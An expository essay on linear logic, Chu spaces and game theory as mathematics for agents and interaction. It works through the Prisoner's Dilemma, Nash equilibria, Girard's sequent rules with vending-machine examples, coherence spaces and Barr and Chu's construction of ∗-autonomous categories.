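# Chu spaces, linear logic and compositional games as mathematics for agents and interaction

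## Agents, interaction and what would count as insight

Linear logic, Chu spaces, game semantics and open games are related bodies of mathematics about outcomes that no party determines alone. Linear logic, introduced in 1987, is a logic in which using a premise uses it up. A Chu space, an idea from 1979, is a table whose rows belong to one side, whose columns belong to the other, and whose entries record what happens when the two meet. Game semantics treats a proof or a computer program as a strategy for playing against its environment, and an open game is a game that can be connected to other games. Logicians and computer scientists built most of this for their own purposes. Some economists, physicists and artificial intelligence researchers later took it up because it seems to bear on two questions they share: how to describe two or more parties whose choices together determine what happens,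 and how to reason about a large system from facts about its parts. The questions are closely linked because each part of a system belongs to the environment of every other part.

### The usual picture of an agent

Most formal work on agents starts from a loop in which, at each time step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes this traditional framework, then replaces it with one in which the environment computes the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the loop with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and playing well means finding the input with the best output. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that weighs every computable environment,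 uses the same loop. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff. Emmy has no function to optimise. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To calculate the expected value of taking the five by conditional probability, she must divide by the probability that she takes it, which is zero. This problem doesn't arise in the loop, where the action is a free input by assumption.

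The loop also assumes a fixed boundary around the agent and a fixed list of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices like these, which an observer has to make first. In an example they borrow from Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may use it to extend their arm, in which case it seems to belong to the agent, or may simply handle it as an object. Similarly, when a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, one can draw the boundary around the whole network, or around only the last few layers and count the rest as environment. Jiang (2019) showed that quantities such as the optimal policy can change with this choice. Kenton and colleagues note that their method for finding agents in a causal model (a diagram of what influences what) gives an answer relative to the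 variables in the model.

Abel and colleagues argue that having a goal and adapting to circumstances also depend on the observer's frame. Their argument for this is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that does not follow from a frame being necessary, and they themselves raise the possibility that some frames predict better than others. The dependence on boundary and variables is better supported.

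### Two parties and a table

Game theory drops the asymmetry between agent and environment and gives every party a list of options. A normal-form game consists of some number of players, a finite set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The most famous one is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two arrested robbers, held apart, can each stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), historians usually credit Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Any payoffs with the right ranking will do. These are common ones, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

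| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So Row does better to defect either way, and by symmetry so does Column. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If uᵢ is player i's payoff, sᵢ is that player's strategy and s₋ᵢ is everyone else's, the condition is that uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy t. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since switching alone lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0. In each of the other three cells, a cooperating player would gain by defecting.

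Some games have no equilibrium if each player must pick a single strategy. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every finite game has one if players may randomise. The proof takes about a page. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. Any mixture of best replies is also a best reply, so the set of combinations that counter a given one is convex. The payoffs are continuous, so the graph of the countering relation is closed. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some combination therefore counters itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

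*An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) points out that game theorists usually analyse a game as a whole. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why it is hard to work from the parts. Suppose two players play it repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one. Both use GRIM, a strategy Nash described in his comments on a draft by Flood, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. Continuing to cooperate brings an expected total of 3/(1−δ). Defecting brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is at least one half. The repeated game then has an equilibrium in which nobody ever defects, even though mutual defection is the only equilibrium of each round taken alone, so the equilibria of the rounds are not enough to work out those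 of the whole game.

### Four ideas from category theory

Category theory is the branch of mathematics whose basic operation is joining things together. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced it in 1945 to unify constructions from different areas of mathematics. *Categories for the practising physicist* (Coecke and Paquette, 2009) explains it using cooking, an example worth reusing here.

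A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If f is an arrow from A to B and g is an arrow from B to C, they compose to give an arrow g ∘ f from A to C. For example, the objects could be kinds of food and the arrows ways of turning one into another. If f is boiling a raw potato and g is salting a boiled one, g ∘ f is boiling and then salting. Composition satisfies two laws. Bracketing makes no difference, so h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f, and every object has an identity arrow (doing nothing to the potato) that leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged.

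A functor is a map from one category to another that respects this structure. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, with F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f), and it sends identities to identities. Pricing a recipe is an everyday case. If boiling costs 30 cents in gas and salting costs 1 cent, boiling and then salting costs 31, and doing nothing costs nothing. The target here is a very small category, with a single object and with amounts of money as arrows, which compose by addition. (For this to work, recipes with different steps must count as different arrows even when the dish comes out the same.)

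A monoidal product, written ⊗, puts things side by side. If A is a raw potato and D a raw carrot, A ⊗ D is the pair of them on the counter, and if h is frying the carrot, f ⊗ h is boiling the potato while frying the carrot. Let k be peppering the fried carrot. Then the two ways of combining arrows obey the interchange law:

(g ∘ f) ⊗ (k ∘ h) = (g ⊗ k) ∘ (f ⊗ h)

On the left, one cook boils and then salts while another fries and then peppers. On the right, they boil and fry at the same time, and then salt and pepper at the same time. The law treats these as the same process. The total price is the same on both sides, because a sum doesn't depend on order. Cooking time can differ if we calculate it in the obvious way, by adding the times of successive steps and taking the longer of two simultaneous ones. If boiling takes 20 minutes, salting 1, frying 5 and peppering 10, the left side takes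 21 minutes and the right side takes 30, because on the right the cook who fries has to wait for the boiling to finish before peppering. A sensible measurement can therefore fail to respect composition.

A duality gives each object a partner and each arrow a partner running the opposite way, which reverses the order of composition. Applying it twice leads back to the start. For example, if Anna has lent money to Ben and Ben has lent money to Carla, the loans run from Anna through Ben to Carla. Read as debts, the same facts run from Carla through Ben to Anna, and reversing the debts gives the loans again. If a table sets one party's options against another's, its dual is the same table with rows and columns swapped. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) uses this for tables of an agent's options against an environment's, where the swap exchanges the roles of agent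 and environment.

### A test for insight

All of that is vocabulary, and vocabulary is cheap. Mathematicians can code almost anything as almost anything else. Abramsky (2012), in *Logic and Categories As Tools For Building Theories*, makes this complaint about set theory: one can code the natural numbers as sets in many different ways, and the coding adds irrelevant detail without bringing out what numbers do. The complaint applies just as well to a proof that games, say, are a kind of Chu space. Something more has to come of it. A result gives insight, in the sense used from here on, if it does at least one of four things:

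1. It proves a fact about interaction that nobody knew before, or that nobody could state.
2. It guarantees a property of a whole from properties of its parts.
3. It rules something out.
4. It makes a calculation possible, or measurably cheaper.

Anything else is a restatement, though it may still be useful notation.

Nash's theorem meets the first criterion because it was new, except for two-player games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed. For those games, Nash remarks that the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the "main theorem" that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already published.

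The second item comes from computer science. Abramsky contrasts monolithic modelling, in which one writes down a whole system and then analyses it, with compositional modelling, in which one builds the system S out of parts S₁, …, Sₙ by a known operation. One then looks for a rule stating that S has property φ whenever each part Sᵢ has property φᵢ. With such a rule, an engineer can establish φ by checking the parts, without examining the whole system. The rule is more useful the less one needs to know about each part, and it saves hardly any work if it requires a complete description of every part.

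Sometimes no such rule exists, and proving that is an insight of the third kind. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) gives a small example. Suppose one person has an infection, a second is vulnerable, and a third is a go-between. Two local authorities each hold records of who has been in contact with whom, and each reports only whether its records contain a chain of contacts from the infected person to the vulnerable one. If one authority has recorded contact between the infected person and the go-between, and the other has recorded contact between the go-between and the vulnerable person, both report "no", but the combined records contain a chain. If both files were empty, both authorities would also report "no", and the combined records would contain no chain. Because the same pair of reports can go with either answer, no rule for merging the reports can always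 be right, and the authorities have to share more of their data.

For the fourth item, Piedeleu and Zanasi give the example of the ZX-calculus, a language of diagrams that generalises quantum circuit drawings and is the basis of leading algorithms for simplifying quantum circuits. Counting the gates before and after simplification provides the sort of evidence needed to satisfy "measurably", whereas a report that the diagrams make things clearer would not be enough.

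The test is strict, and category theorists could fairly object that it undervalues unification. *Physics, Topology, Logic and Computation* (2009) uses category theory to build a dictionary between those four fields, and Abramsky argues that categorical definitions help researchers see which questions to ask next. Both are real benefits, but credit should wait until someone uses the dictionary to transfer a theorem from one field to another or answers one of the questions.

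A trivial translation shows what failing looks like. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma table and write it as two matrices, A for Row's payoffs and B for Column's:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | 5, 1 |
| B | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

An equilibrium in single strategies is now a position where the entry of A is the largest in its column and the entry of B is the largest in its row. Only the bottom right position qualifies, and finding it takes the same comparisons as before. B is A with rows and columns swapped, so the game treats both players alike, but the original table already showed this. The new notation is useful for writing expected payoffs. If Row randomises with probabilities x and Column with probabilities y, Row's expected payoff is xᵀAy, which is shorter to write than a sum of four terms but no quicker to compute. The translation proves nothing new, guarantees nothing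 about larger games, excludes nothing and saves no work. If somebody then used a theorem about matrices to find equilibria faster, that theorem would pass the test, and the translation would have been a step towards it.

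## Linear logic from 1987: formulas as resources and choices

In ordinary logic, a premise can be reused. If A holds and A implies B, then B holds and A still holds. But someone who spends a coin on a cup of tea no longer has the coin. Girard (1987) developed a logic in which premises are used up in the same way. The paper is 102 pages long, and *Theoretical Computer Science* published it with a note that it had not gone through normal refereeing because of its length and novelty.

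### Why copying and discarding went

Girard started from the sequent calculus, a system for writing proofs that Gerhard Gentzen devised in the 1930s. A sequent has the form A₁, …, Aₘ ⊢ B₁, …, Bₙ. Melliès (2006), in *Categorical Semantics of Linear Logic*, explains the ordinary meaning: whenever all the formulas on the left are true, at least one on the right is. Proofs begin with sequents of the form A ⊢ A, and rules turn old sequents into new ones. Two of Gentzen's rules affect only how many formulas there are. If Γ and Δ stand for any lists of formulas, they are:

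- Weakening: from Γ ⊢ Δ, infer Γ, A ⊢ Δ.
- Contraction: from Γ, A, A ⊢ Δ, infer Γ, A ⊢ Δ.

Both have a version for the right-hand side too. Weakening lets a proof ignore an assumption, and contraction lets it use one assumption twice.

Curien (2004), in *Introduction to linear logic and ludics, Part I*, compares contraction and weakening to unfair trades. Let A be 20 euros and B something for sale. If A, A ⊢ B, then B costs 40 euros, but contraction would let the customer buy it for 20. If A ⊢ B, weakening would have the customer hand over something extra and get nothing for it.

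Girard's own argument had to do with constructive proof. A constructive proof of "A or B" has to prove one of the two. A classical proof need not, as this one of "A or not A" shows:

1. A ⊢ A
2. ⊢ A, ¬A
3. ⊢ A ∨ ¬A, A ∨ ¬A
4. ⊢ A ∨ ¬A

Line 2 moves A across the ⊢ and negates it. Line 3 expands each formula into the same disjunction. Line 4 merges the two copies by contraction, which leaves a proof of the disjunction that establishes neither A nor ¬A. Intuitionistic logic, the usual logic of constructive proof, allows at most one formula on the right, so there are never two copies to merge. Girard concluded that intuitionistic logic blocks such proofs because it bans contraction on the right. He extended the ban to the left, dropped weakening as well, and allowed any number of formulas on the right, as on the left. This restored the symmetry between the two sides that intuitionistic logic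 had given up.

Others had dropped such rules before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) mentions Lambek, who published a calculus without either rule in 1958, and the relevant logicians, who reject weakening. Girard's innovation, according to Curien, was to bring both rules back, but only for specially marked formulas.

### Your choice and mine

Suppose a vending machine sells tea (T) and soup (S) at one coin (C) each, so that C ⊢ T and C ⊢ S. Logicians have two ways to combine these with "and". They can pool the premises of the two proofs, or they can require both proofs to start from the same premises. With weakening and contraction the two rules come to the same thing. Without them, pooling gives C, C ⊢ T ⊗ S, meaning that two coins buy a tea and a soup. Sharing gives C ⊢ T & S, meaning that one coin buys whichever of the two the customer wants. "Or" splits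 in the same way. The full rules are:

| Formula | Right rule: how to supply it | Left rule: how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ B (tensor) | from Γ₁ ⊢ A, Δ₁ and Γ₂ ⊢ B, Δ₂ infer Γ₁, Γ₂ ⊢ A ⊗ B, Δ₁, Δ₂ | from Γ, A, B ⊢ Δ infer Γ, A ⊗ B ⊢ Δ |
| A & B (with) | from Γ ⊢ A, Δ and Γ ⊢ B, Δ infer Γ ⊢ A & B, Δ | from Γ, A ⊢ Δ or Γ, B ⊢ Δ infer Γ, A & B ⊢ Δ |
| A ⊕ B (plus) | from Γ ⊢ A, Δ or Γ ⊢ B, Δ infer Γ ⊢ A ⊕ B, Δ | from Γ, A ⊢ Δ and Γ, B ⊢ Δ infer Γ, A ⊕ B ⊢ Δ |
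| A ⊸ B (linear implication) | from Γ, A ⊢ B, Δ infer Γ ⊢ A ⊸ B, Δ | from Γ₁ ⊢ A, Δ₁ and Γ₂, B ⊢ Δ₂ infer Γ₁, Γ₂, A ⊸ B ⊢ Δ₁, Δ₂ |
| A ⅋ B (par) | from Γ ⊢ A, B, Δ infer Γ ⊢ A ⅋ B, Δ | from Γ₁, A ⊢ Δ₁ and Γ₂, B ⊢ Δ₂ infer Γ₁, Γ₂, A ⅋ B ⊢ Δ₁, Δ₂ |

"With" (&) and "plus" (⊕) both deliver one of two things, but differ in who picks. Here "I" am the author of the proof, who supplies what is to the right of the ⊢, and "you" are whoever receives it. To supply T & S, I need a way to turn the coin into tea and a way to turn it into soup, because you will pick. To supply T ⊕ S, I need only one of them, because I pick. On the left of the ⊢, the roles reverse. If somebody supplies me with T & S, I pick. If they supply me with T ⊕ S, they pick and I have to be ready for either, which is why the left rule for ⊕ has two premises. This is the first place where two sides appear inside a logic, since "and"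 and "or" in ordinary logic combine truth values without anyone making a choice.

Curien borrows a larger example from Yves Lafont, a menu at 17 euros:

17 euros ⊢ (quiche & salad) ⊗ (chicken & fish) ⊗ (banana & (profiteroles ⊕ tarte tatin))

The manager has to divide the money first, perhaps into 5 euros for the starter, 8 for the main course and 4 for dessert, because ⊗ needs separate resources for each course. The customer then chooses within each course. A customer who turns down the banana gets the chef's surprise, which the restaurant chooses. The printed menu uses the word "or" for all four choices.

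When I search for a proof backwards, the choices I make are also the ones I can get wrong. If Γ ⊢ A & B has a proof, then so do its premises Γ ⊢ A and Γ ⊢ B, and I lose nothing by splitting the problem in two. For A ⊕ B, I have to commit to one side, and it may be the side without a proof. The choice for ⊗ can also go wrong, since the manager may divide the 17 euros badly.

Linear implication describes the machine. To build a machine of type C ⊸ T, I show how to get tea given a coin. To use one, I put in a coin and then have the tea to use. This uses up both the machine and the coin, so a machine of this type holds a single cup.

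### Negation as changing sides

In linear logic, negating a formula moves it across the ⊢. From Γ ⊢ A, Δ one infers Γ, A^⊥ ⊢ Δ, and from Γ, A ⊢ Δ one infers Γ ⊢ A^⊥, Δ. So C^⊥ isn't the claim that there is no coin. It is a demand for a coin, like the slot on the front of the machine. Girard puts this in terms of questions and answers: an answer of type A is a question of type A^⊥. Changing sides twice leads back to the start, so A^⊥⊥ = A, and each connective turns into a partner:

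- (A ⊗ B)^⊥ = A^⊥ ⅋ B^⊥
- (A & B)^⊥ = A^⊥ ⊕ B^⊥

By the second equation, your choice and my choice are the same choice seen from opposite sides. Par (⅋) comes from the first equation. Girard calls it the most hidden of the connectives, and he found it purely formally, as the dual of ⊗. The vending machine illustrates it well, because C ⊸ T is defined as C^⊥ ⅋ T, a slot and a tray that work together. A supplier of C^⊥ ⊗ T would need a slot and a cup of tea from separate sources, and could not use the coin that goes into the slot to pay for the tea.

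The law of excluded middle now has two versions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A ⊕ A^⊥ has no proof in general, because I would have to choose A or A^⊥ without knowing anything about A, and the trick in line 4 above is no longer available. A ⅋ A^⊥ is provable because it is just A ⊸ A, which constructivists also accept.

### Unlimited supplies

A logic in which every assumption works exactly once is too weak for mathematics. Girard therefore added two marks, ! ("of course") and ? ("why not"), which he called exponentials. On the left of the ⊢, the rules for ! are:

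- From Γ ⊢ Δ, infer Γ, !A ⊢ Δ (ignore the supply).
- From Γ, !A, !A ⊢ Δ, infer Γ, !A ⊢ Δ (draw on it repeatedly).
- From Γ, A ⊢ Δ, infer Γ, !A ⊢ Δ (draw on it once).

The only right rule for ! is to infer !Γ ⊢ !A, ?Δ from !Γ ⊢ A, ?Δ, where every formula in !Γ is marked with ! and every formula in ?Δ with ?. This means I can promise an unlimited supply of A only if everything I make it from is unlimited. Exchanging left with right and ! with ? gives the rules for ?, and (!A)^⊥ = ?(A^⊥).

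A machine that exchanges a coin C for a tea T and never runs out has type !(C ⊸ T). With it one can prove C, C, !(C ⊸ T) ⊢ T ⊗ T, which is not provable with a plain C ⊸ T. The negation of !(C ⊸ T) is ?(C ⊗ T^⊥), a queue of unknown length in which each customer brings a coin and wants a tea. A price on a notice can also be used any number of times. Girard remarks that deriving B with A as a standing axiom amounts to proving !A ⊸ B rather than A ⊸ B, because a proof may use an axiom repeatedly. The ordinary implication A ⇒ B becomes !A ⊸ B, and such translations embed all of intuitionistic logic in linear logic.

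### One sale, step by step

The cut rule joins a proof of Γ₁ ⊢ A, Δ₁ and a proof of A, Γ₂ ⊢ Δ₂ into a proof of Γ₁, Γ₂ ⊢ Δ₁, Δ₂. The first proof supplies A, the second uses it, and the conclusion omits it. Cut elimination rewrites a proof until it contains no cuts.

Take a machine that accepts a coin and lets the customer choose. Its proof starts from C ⊢ T and C ⊢ S, which count here as given, gets C ⊢ T & S by the right rule for "with", and ends with ⊢ C ⊸ (T & S). A customer who wants tea has a different proof. It turns T ⊢ T into T & S ⊢ T by the left rule for "with", choosing tea, and then uses C ⊢ C to reach C, C ⊸ (T & S) ⊢ T. A cut on C ⊸ (T & S) joins the two and gives C ⊢ T. Eliminating the cut takes four steps:

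1. Both proofs introduced the ⊸ in their last step. The cut breaks up into a cut on C and a cut on T & S, which are smaller formulas.
2. The cut on C joins the customer's C ⊢ C to the machine's C ⊢ T & S. A cut against a sequent of the form A ⊢ A simply vanishes, so this leaves C ⊢ T & S. The coin is in the slot.
3. In the cut on T & S, the machine has two branches ready and the customer has chosen one. The branch for tea stays and the branch for soup goes, which leaves a cut on T between C ⊢ T and T ⊢ T.
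4. That cut vanishes too, and what remains is the machine's own proof of C ⊢ T. The tea is in the tray.

Information travelled in both directions, and the result depended on both proofs, because the machine's proof doesn't determine which drink comes out and the customer's contains no way of making tea.

Girard regards cut elimination as the running of a program, and proved that it always terminates, even for a much stronger system with quantifiers over propositions. The ban on copying also makes it fast. Curien explains why this holds for functional programs in which each variable occurs at most once. Such a program runs by substituting arguments for variables, and each substitution shortens it, so the number of steps is at most proportional to its length. Programs that copy can take exponential time or worse.

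### Coherence spaces

The coin examples came after the mathematics. In the mid-1980s Girard was simplifying Scott domains, the standard mathematical models of functional programs, and arrived at what he called coherent spaces, now usually called coherence spaces. A coherence space is a set of points in which some pairs are coherent, or compatible, and every point is coherent with itself. A piece of data is a clique, a set of points that are all coherent with one another. The space for a yes-or-no answer has two points, yes and no, which are not coherent with each other. Its cliques are {yes}, {no} and the empty set, which stands for no answer yet.

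A program from X to Y becomes a function from cliques of X to cliques of Y. Girard required these functions to be stable, which ensures that whenever a point z appears in the output, there is a smallest finite part a of the input that is enough to produce it. The pairs (a, z) then describe the function completely. If p and q are coherent points of X, the pair (∅, z) means the function outputs z without using its input, ({p}, z) means it needs p, and ({p, q}, z) means it needs both.

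Girard called a function linear if every a in its list has exactly one point. He then defined a space !X whose points are the finite cliques of X, with two of them coherent if their union is also a clique. In !X the clique {p, q} is a single point. So any stable function from X to Y is a linear function from !X to Y, and

X ⇒ Y = !X ⊸ Y.

Implication, which everyone had taken as basic, turned out to be made of two simpler operations. Schellinx (1994) calls it remarkable that this splitting of spaces corresponds to banning weakening and contraction in the sequent calculus and then reintroducing them in marked form.

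The same definitions also give negation. Exchanging "coherent" and "incoherent" for distinct points of X gives a dual space X^⊥, and every linear function from X to Y also gives one from Y^⊥ to X^⊥. A clique of X and a clique of X^⊥ have at most one point in common, since two shared points would have to be both coherent and incoherent. In the menu example, if tea and soup have one point each, t and s, these points are coherent in T & S, so the supplier can offer the clique {t, s}. They are incoherent in the dual space, so the customer can answer with {t} or {s} but not both. The point shared by the two cliques is the drink the customer gets. In T ⊕ S, the supplier must choose {t} or {s}, and the customer must be ready for either with {t, s}.

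Coherence spaces don't capture some of the distinctions in linear logic. For example, the formula 1 plays the same role for ⊗ as the number one does for multiplication. It has the same coherence space as its negation ⊥, although the logic doesn't prove the two equivalent.

### The categories that were already there

Michael Barr had published a book on categories with this kind of duality in 1979. Barr (1999) restates the definition in *∗-Autonomous categories and linear logic*. The category must have a monoidal product ⊗ that is symmetric, meaning that A ⊗ B and B ⊗ A are interchangeable. For all A and B, it must also have a function object A ⊸ B such that arrows from A ⊗ X to B correspond exactly to arrows from X to A ⊸ B. For a fixed object ⊥, A^⊥ stands for A ⊸ ⊥. There is always a natural arrow from A to A^⊥⊥, and the category is ∗-autonomous if this arrow has an inverse for every A.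 The par of A and B is then (A^⊥ ⊗ B^⊥)^⊥ and needs no axioms of its own.

Barr's likely prototype is the category of finite-dimensional vector spaces, where A^⊥ is the usual dual space (the duality fails in infinite dimensions). ⊗ and ⅋ coincide in that category and in the category of sets and relations. The definition also allows them to differ, as they do in the category of complete semilattices, which are ordered sets where every subset has a greatest lower bound.

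In *Linear logic, ∗-autonomous categories and cofree coalgebras* (1989), Seely asked which categories correspond to linear logic in the way that a well-known class of categories corresponds to ordinary typed programs. He found that Barr had already answered the question. Formulas are objects, proofs are arrows, and a cut is a composition, with proofs that differ only in inessential ways treated as the same arrow. The part of the logic with ⊗, ⅋, ⊸ and negation needs a ∗-autonomous category, and "with" and "plus" need products as well. For !, Seely required a functor with arrows for using !A once, discarding it and copying it. Bellin, in *Chu's construction* (2003), reports that getting the exponentials right took considerable further effort, at least in the intuitionistic version.

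Cockett and Seely, in *Weakly distributive categories*, later found exactly what a category needs in order to interpret the cut rule, namely an arrow from A ⊗ (B ⅋ D) to (A ⊗ B) ⅋ D. For the vending machine it gives

C ⊗ (C^⊥ ⅋ T) → (C ⊗ C^⊥) ⅋ T → ⊥ ⅋ T ≅ T.

The first arrow brings the coin to the slot, the second cancels one against the other, and the tea is left.

### Verdict

Linear logic passes the test for insight because it can express the fact that one coin buys tea or soup but not both, whereas weakening and contraction make C ⊢ T & S and C ⊢ T ⊗ S equivalent. It also guarantees that anyone can join two proofs whose formulas match, without looking inside them, and the interaction will end. Gentzen had already shown this for ordinary logic, and linear logic adds a bound on running time when nothing is copied. The match with ∗-autonomous categories deserves less credit on its own,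 since it mainly showed that two groups had found the same structure. Pratt (1997), in *The notion of Chu space*, credits Barr with the essence of the multiplicative part and considers the proof theory a major part of Girard's contribution.

Linear logic leaves out much of what an account of agents needs, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the formulas in a proof search as "agents": B ⅋ C splits into two that work in parallel, and B & C gives two copies of the surrounding world, with B in one and C in the other. But these agents have no goals, beliefs or payoffs. T & S gives the customer the choice but doesn't record whether the customer is thirsty, has heard that the soup is bad, or would pay more for the tea, and the supplier can only prepare for both. The logic also cannot model temporal dependencies because ⊗ is symmetric, as Barr notes in *Non-symmetric ∗-autonomous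 categories*.

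## Chu spaces, 1979 to 1991: interaction as a table

When Michael Barr was drafting his 1979 book on ∗-autonomous categories, he knew of only about half a dozen. An appendix by his student Po-Hsiang Chu gave a method for building infinitely many more. In the simplest case the objects are tables, with rows for one side of an interaction and columns for the other, and each connective of linear logic is a way to make new tables from existing ones.

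### Two tables about a bell

A Chu space over a set K has a set A of rows, a set X of columns and a function r: A × X → K, which gives the entry where a row meets a column. Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues call the rows points and the columns states in *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces* (1999). Most of what follows uses two small tables over K = {0, 1}, where 1 means that a bell rings and 0 means that it stays silent.

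In the first table, Or, each side has a button, and the bell rings if either side presses:

| Or | Column waits | Column presses |
|---|---|---|
| Row waits | 0 | 1 |
| Row presses | 1 | 1 |

In the second, Solo, the row side settles the matter alone. The column side has only one option, which is to listen:

| Solo | Column listens |
|---|---|
| Row keeps the bell silent | 0 |
| Row rings the bell | 1 |

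Swapping the rows and columns of a table P gives its dual, P^⊥. The table Or is symmetric, so it is its own dual. Solo^⊥ has one row and two columns, so the column side decides.

### Why the columns travel backward

A morphism from P = (A, r, X) to Q = (B, s, Y) is a pair of functions, f: A → B and g: Y → X, such that

s(f(a), y) = r(a, g(y)) for every a in A and every y in Y.

The function f carries rows from P to Q, while g carries columns back from Q to P. Suppose the rows of P are French-speaking witnesses, its columns are questions in French, and its entries are the answers, yes or no. The witnesses will appear in an English court, whose table Q has a column for every question in English. The function f puts each witness on the stand, and g is an interpreter who translates each English question into French. The equation requires that, for every English question, the court hears the answer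 the witness gives to the translation. An interpreter who could only translate French questions into English would be no use, because the court might ask a question that isn't the translation of any French one, and the witness would have no answer. It does no harm if some French questions never come up.

Topology has the same reversal. A space can be written as a table whose rows are its points, whose columns are its open sets, and whose entries record which points lie in which sets. The morphisms between such tables are exactly the continuous functions, as nLab's *Chu construction* explains.

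The bell tables are small enough to find every morphism by hand. For a morphism from Or to Solo, g must send Solo's only column to a column of Or. If g sends it to "waits", the equation forces f to send waiting to silence and pressing to ringing. If g sends it to "presses", f must send both rows to ringing. So there are two morphisms, one for each column of Or. Each morphism fixes a column, and the outcome then depends only on the row. The same argument works for any table P over {0, 1}, so the morphisms from P to Solo correspond to the columns of P. By duality, the morphisms from Solo^⊥ to P correspond to its rows.

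There are no morphisms in the other direction, from Solo to Or. A morphism would have to send the row that keeps the bell silent to a row of Or with a 0 in both columns, and Or has no such row. A player who can guarantee silence in Solo cannot do so in Or, because the other side has a button there.

### From vector spaces to tables

In *The Chu Construction*, Barr recalls going to Zürich in 1975 to look for categories of the kind he later called ∗-autonomous. Familiar examples tended to have only part of the structure. Finite abelian groups have function objects but no suitable ⊥, and locally compact abelian groups have a ⊥ (the circle) but lack some function objects.

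Barr kept coming across pairs in textbooks on topological vector spaces, and later traced them to George Mackey's thesis, published in 1945. A pair consists of a space E of vectors, a space E′ of functionals, which are linear ways of measuring a vector, and a rule that assigns a number to each vector and functional. A map from (E, E′) to (F, F′) is a linear function f from E to F such that, for every functional φ in F′, applying f and then φ gives a functional in E′. The map therefore takes functionals backward, from F′ to E′, which is where the backward direction in Chu spaces came from.

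Pairs have an obvious duality, since E and E′ can trade places. What Barr needed was ⊗ and ⊸, and he found them by guessing half of each. For tables, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The rows of P ⊸ Q ought to be the morphisms from P to Q. Its columns are unknown.
2. The rows of P ⊗ Q ought to be pairs (a, b) of a row from each table. Its columns are unknown too.
3. In any ∗-autonomous category, P ⊗ Q = (P ⊸ Q^⊥)^⊥. The outer dual swaps rows and columns, so the columns of P ⊗ Q must be the rows of P ⊸ Q^⊥, which are the morphisms from P to Q^⊥.
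4. Likewise, P ⊸ Q = (P ⊗ Q^⊥)^⊥, so the columns of P ⊸ Q must be pairs (a, y).

Barr points out that this proves nothing, and adds that "amazingly, it all works". There were many unpleasant details to verify, and Chu verified them for a master's degree. Chu's proof covers much more than tables. In place of sets, it allows any category with a symmetric ⊗, function objects and pullbacks. (Pullbacks are what one needs to pick out the pairs (f, g) that satisfy the morphism equation.)

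Pavlović showed in *Chu I* that the Chu construction is the universal way of getting a ∗-autonomous category from a category that has only ⊗ and function objects. Barr also found a route to the construction that doesn't need vector spaces. If K has a single element, every entry is the same and the morphism equation always holds, which makes the guesswork easier. The general construction can then be built on this case. Bellin used the one-element case to analyse proofs. Each formula gets two versions, one as the output of a computation and one as an input, and negation exchanges them.

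### The recipes

Here are all the operations for P = (A, r, X) and Q = (B, s, Y). Devarajan and colleagues give the first three in their paper, and de Paiva gives the last two in *Dialectica and Chu Constructions* (2007).

| Table | Rows | Columns | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ⊗ Q | pairs (a, b) | pairs of functions h: A → Y and k: B → X with s(b, h(a)) = r(a, k(b)) for all a and b | s(b, h(a)) |
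| P ⅋ Q | pairs of functions h: X → B and k: Y → A with s(h(x), y) = r(k(y), x) for all x and y | pairs (x, y) | s(h(x), y) |
| P ⊸ Q | morphisms (f, g) from P to Q | pairs (a, y) | s(f(a), y) |
| P & Q (product) | pairs (a, b) | the columns of P and those of Q | r(a, x) or s(b, y) |
| P ⊕ Q (sum) | the rows of P and those of Q | pairs (x, y) | r(a, x) or s(b, y) |

The last two follow linear logic's rule about choices. The column side chooses between the tables P and Q in P & Q, and the row side chooses in P ⊕ Q. For example, Solo & Solo has four rows and two columns, because the row side fixes two separate bits and the column side picks which one is used.

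In the tensor, a and b can be read as the choices of two teammates, each with their own table. The column h(a) is what the second teammate faces when the first plays a, and k(b) is what the first faces when the second plays b, so each teammate is part of the other's environment. The functions h and k must make both tables give the same entry for every a and b. In P ⅋ Q, the row side has the functions instead. It can choose its row in each table based on the column played in the other, again provided that the two entries agree.

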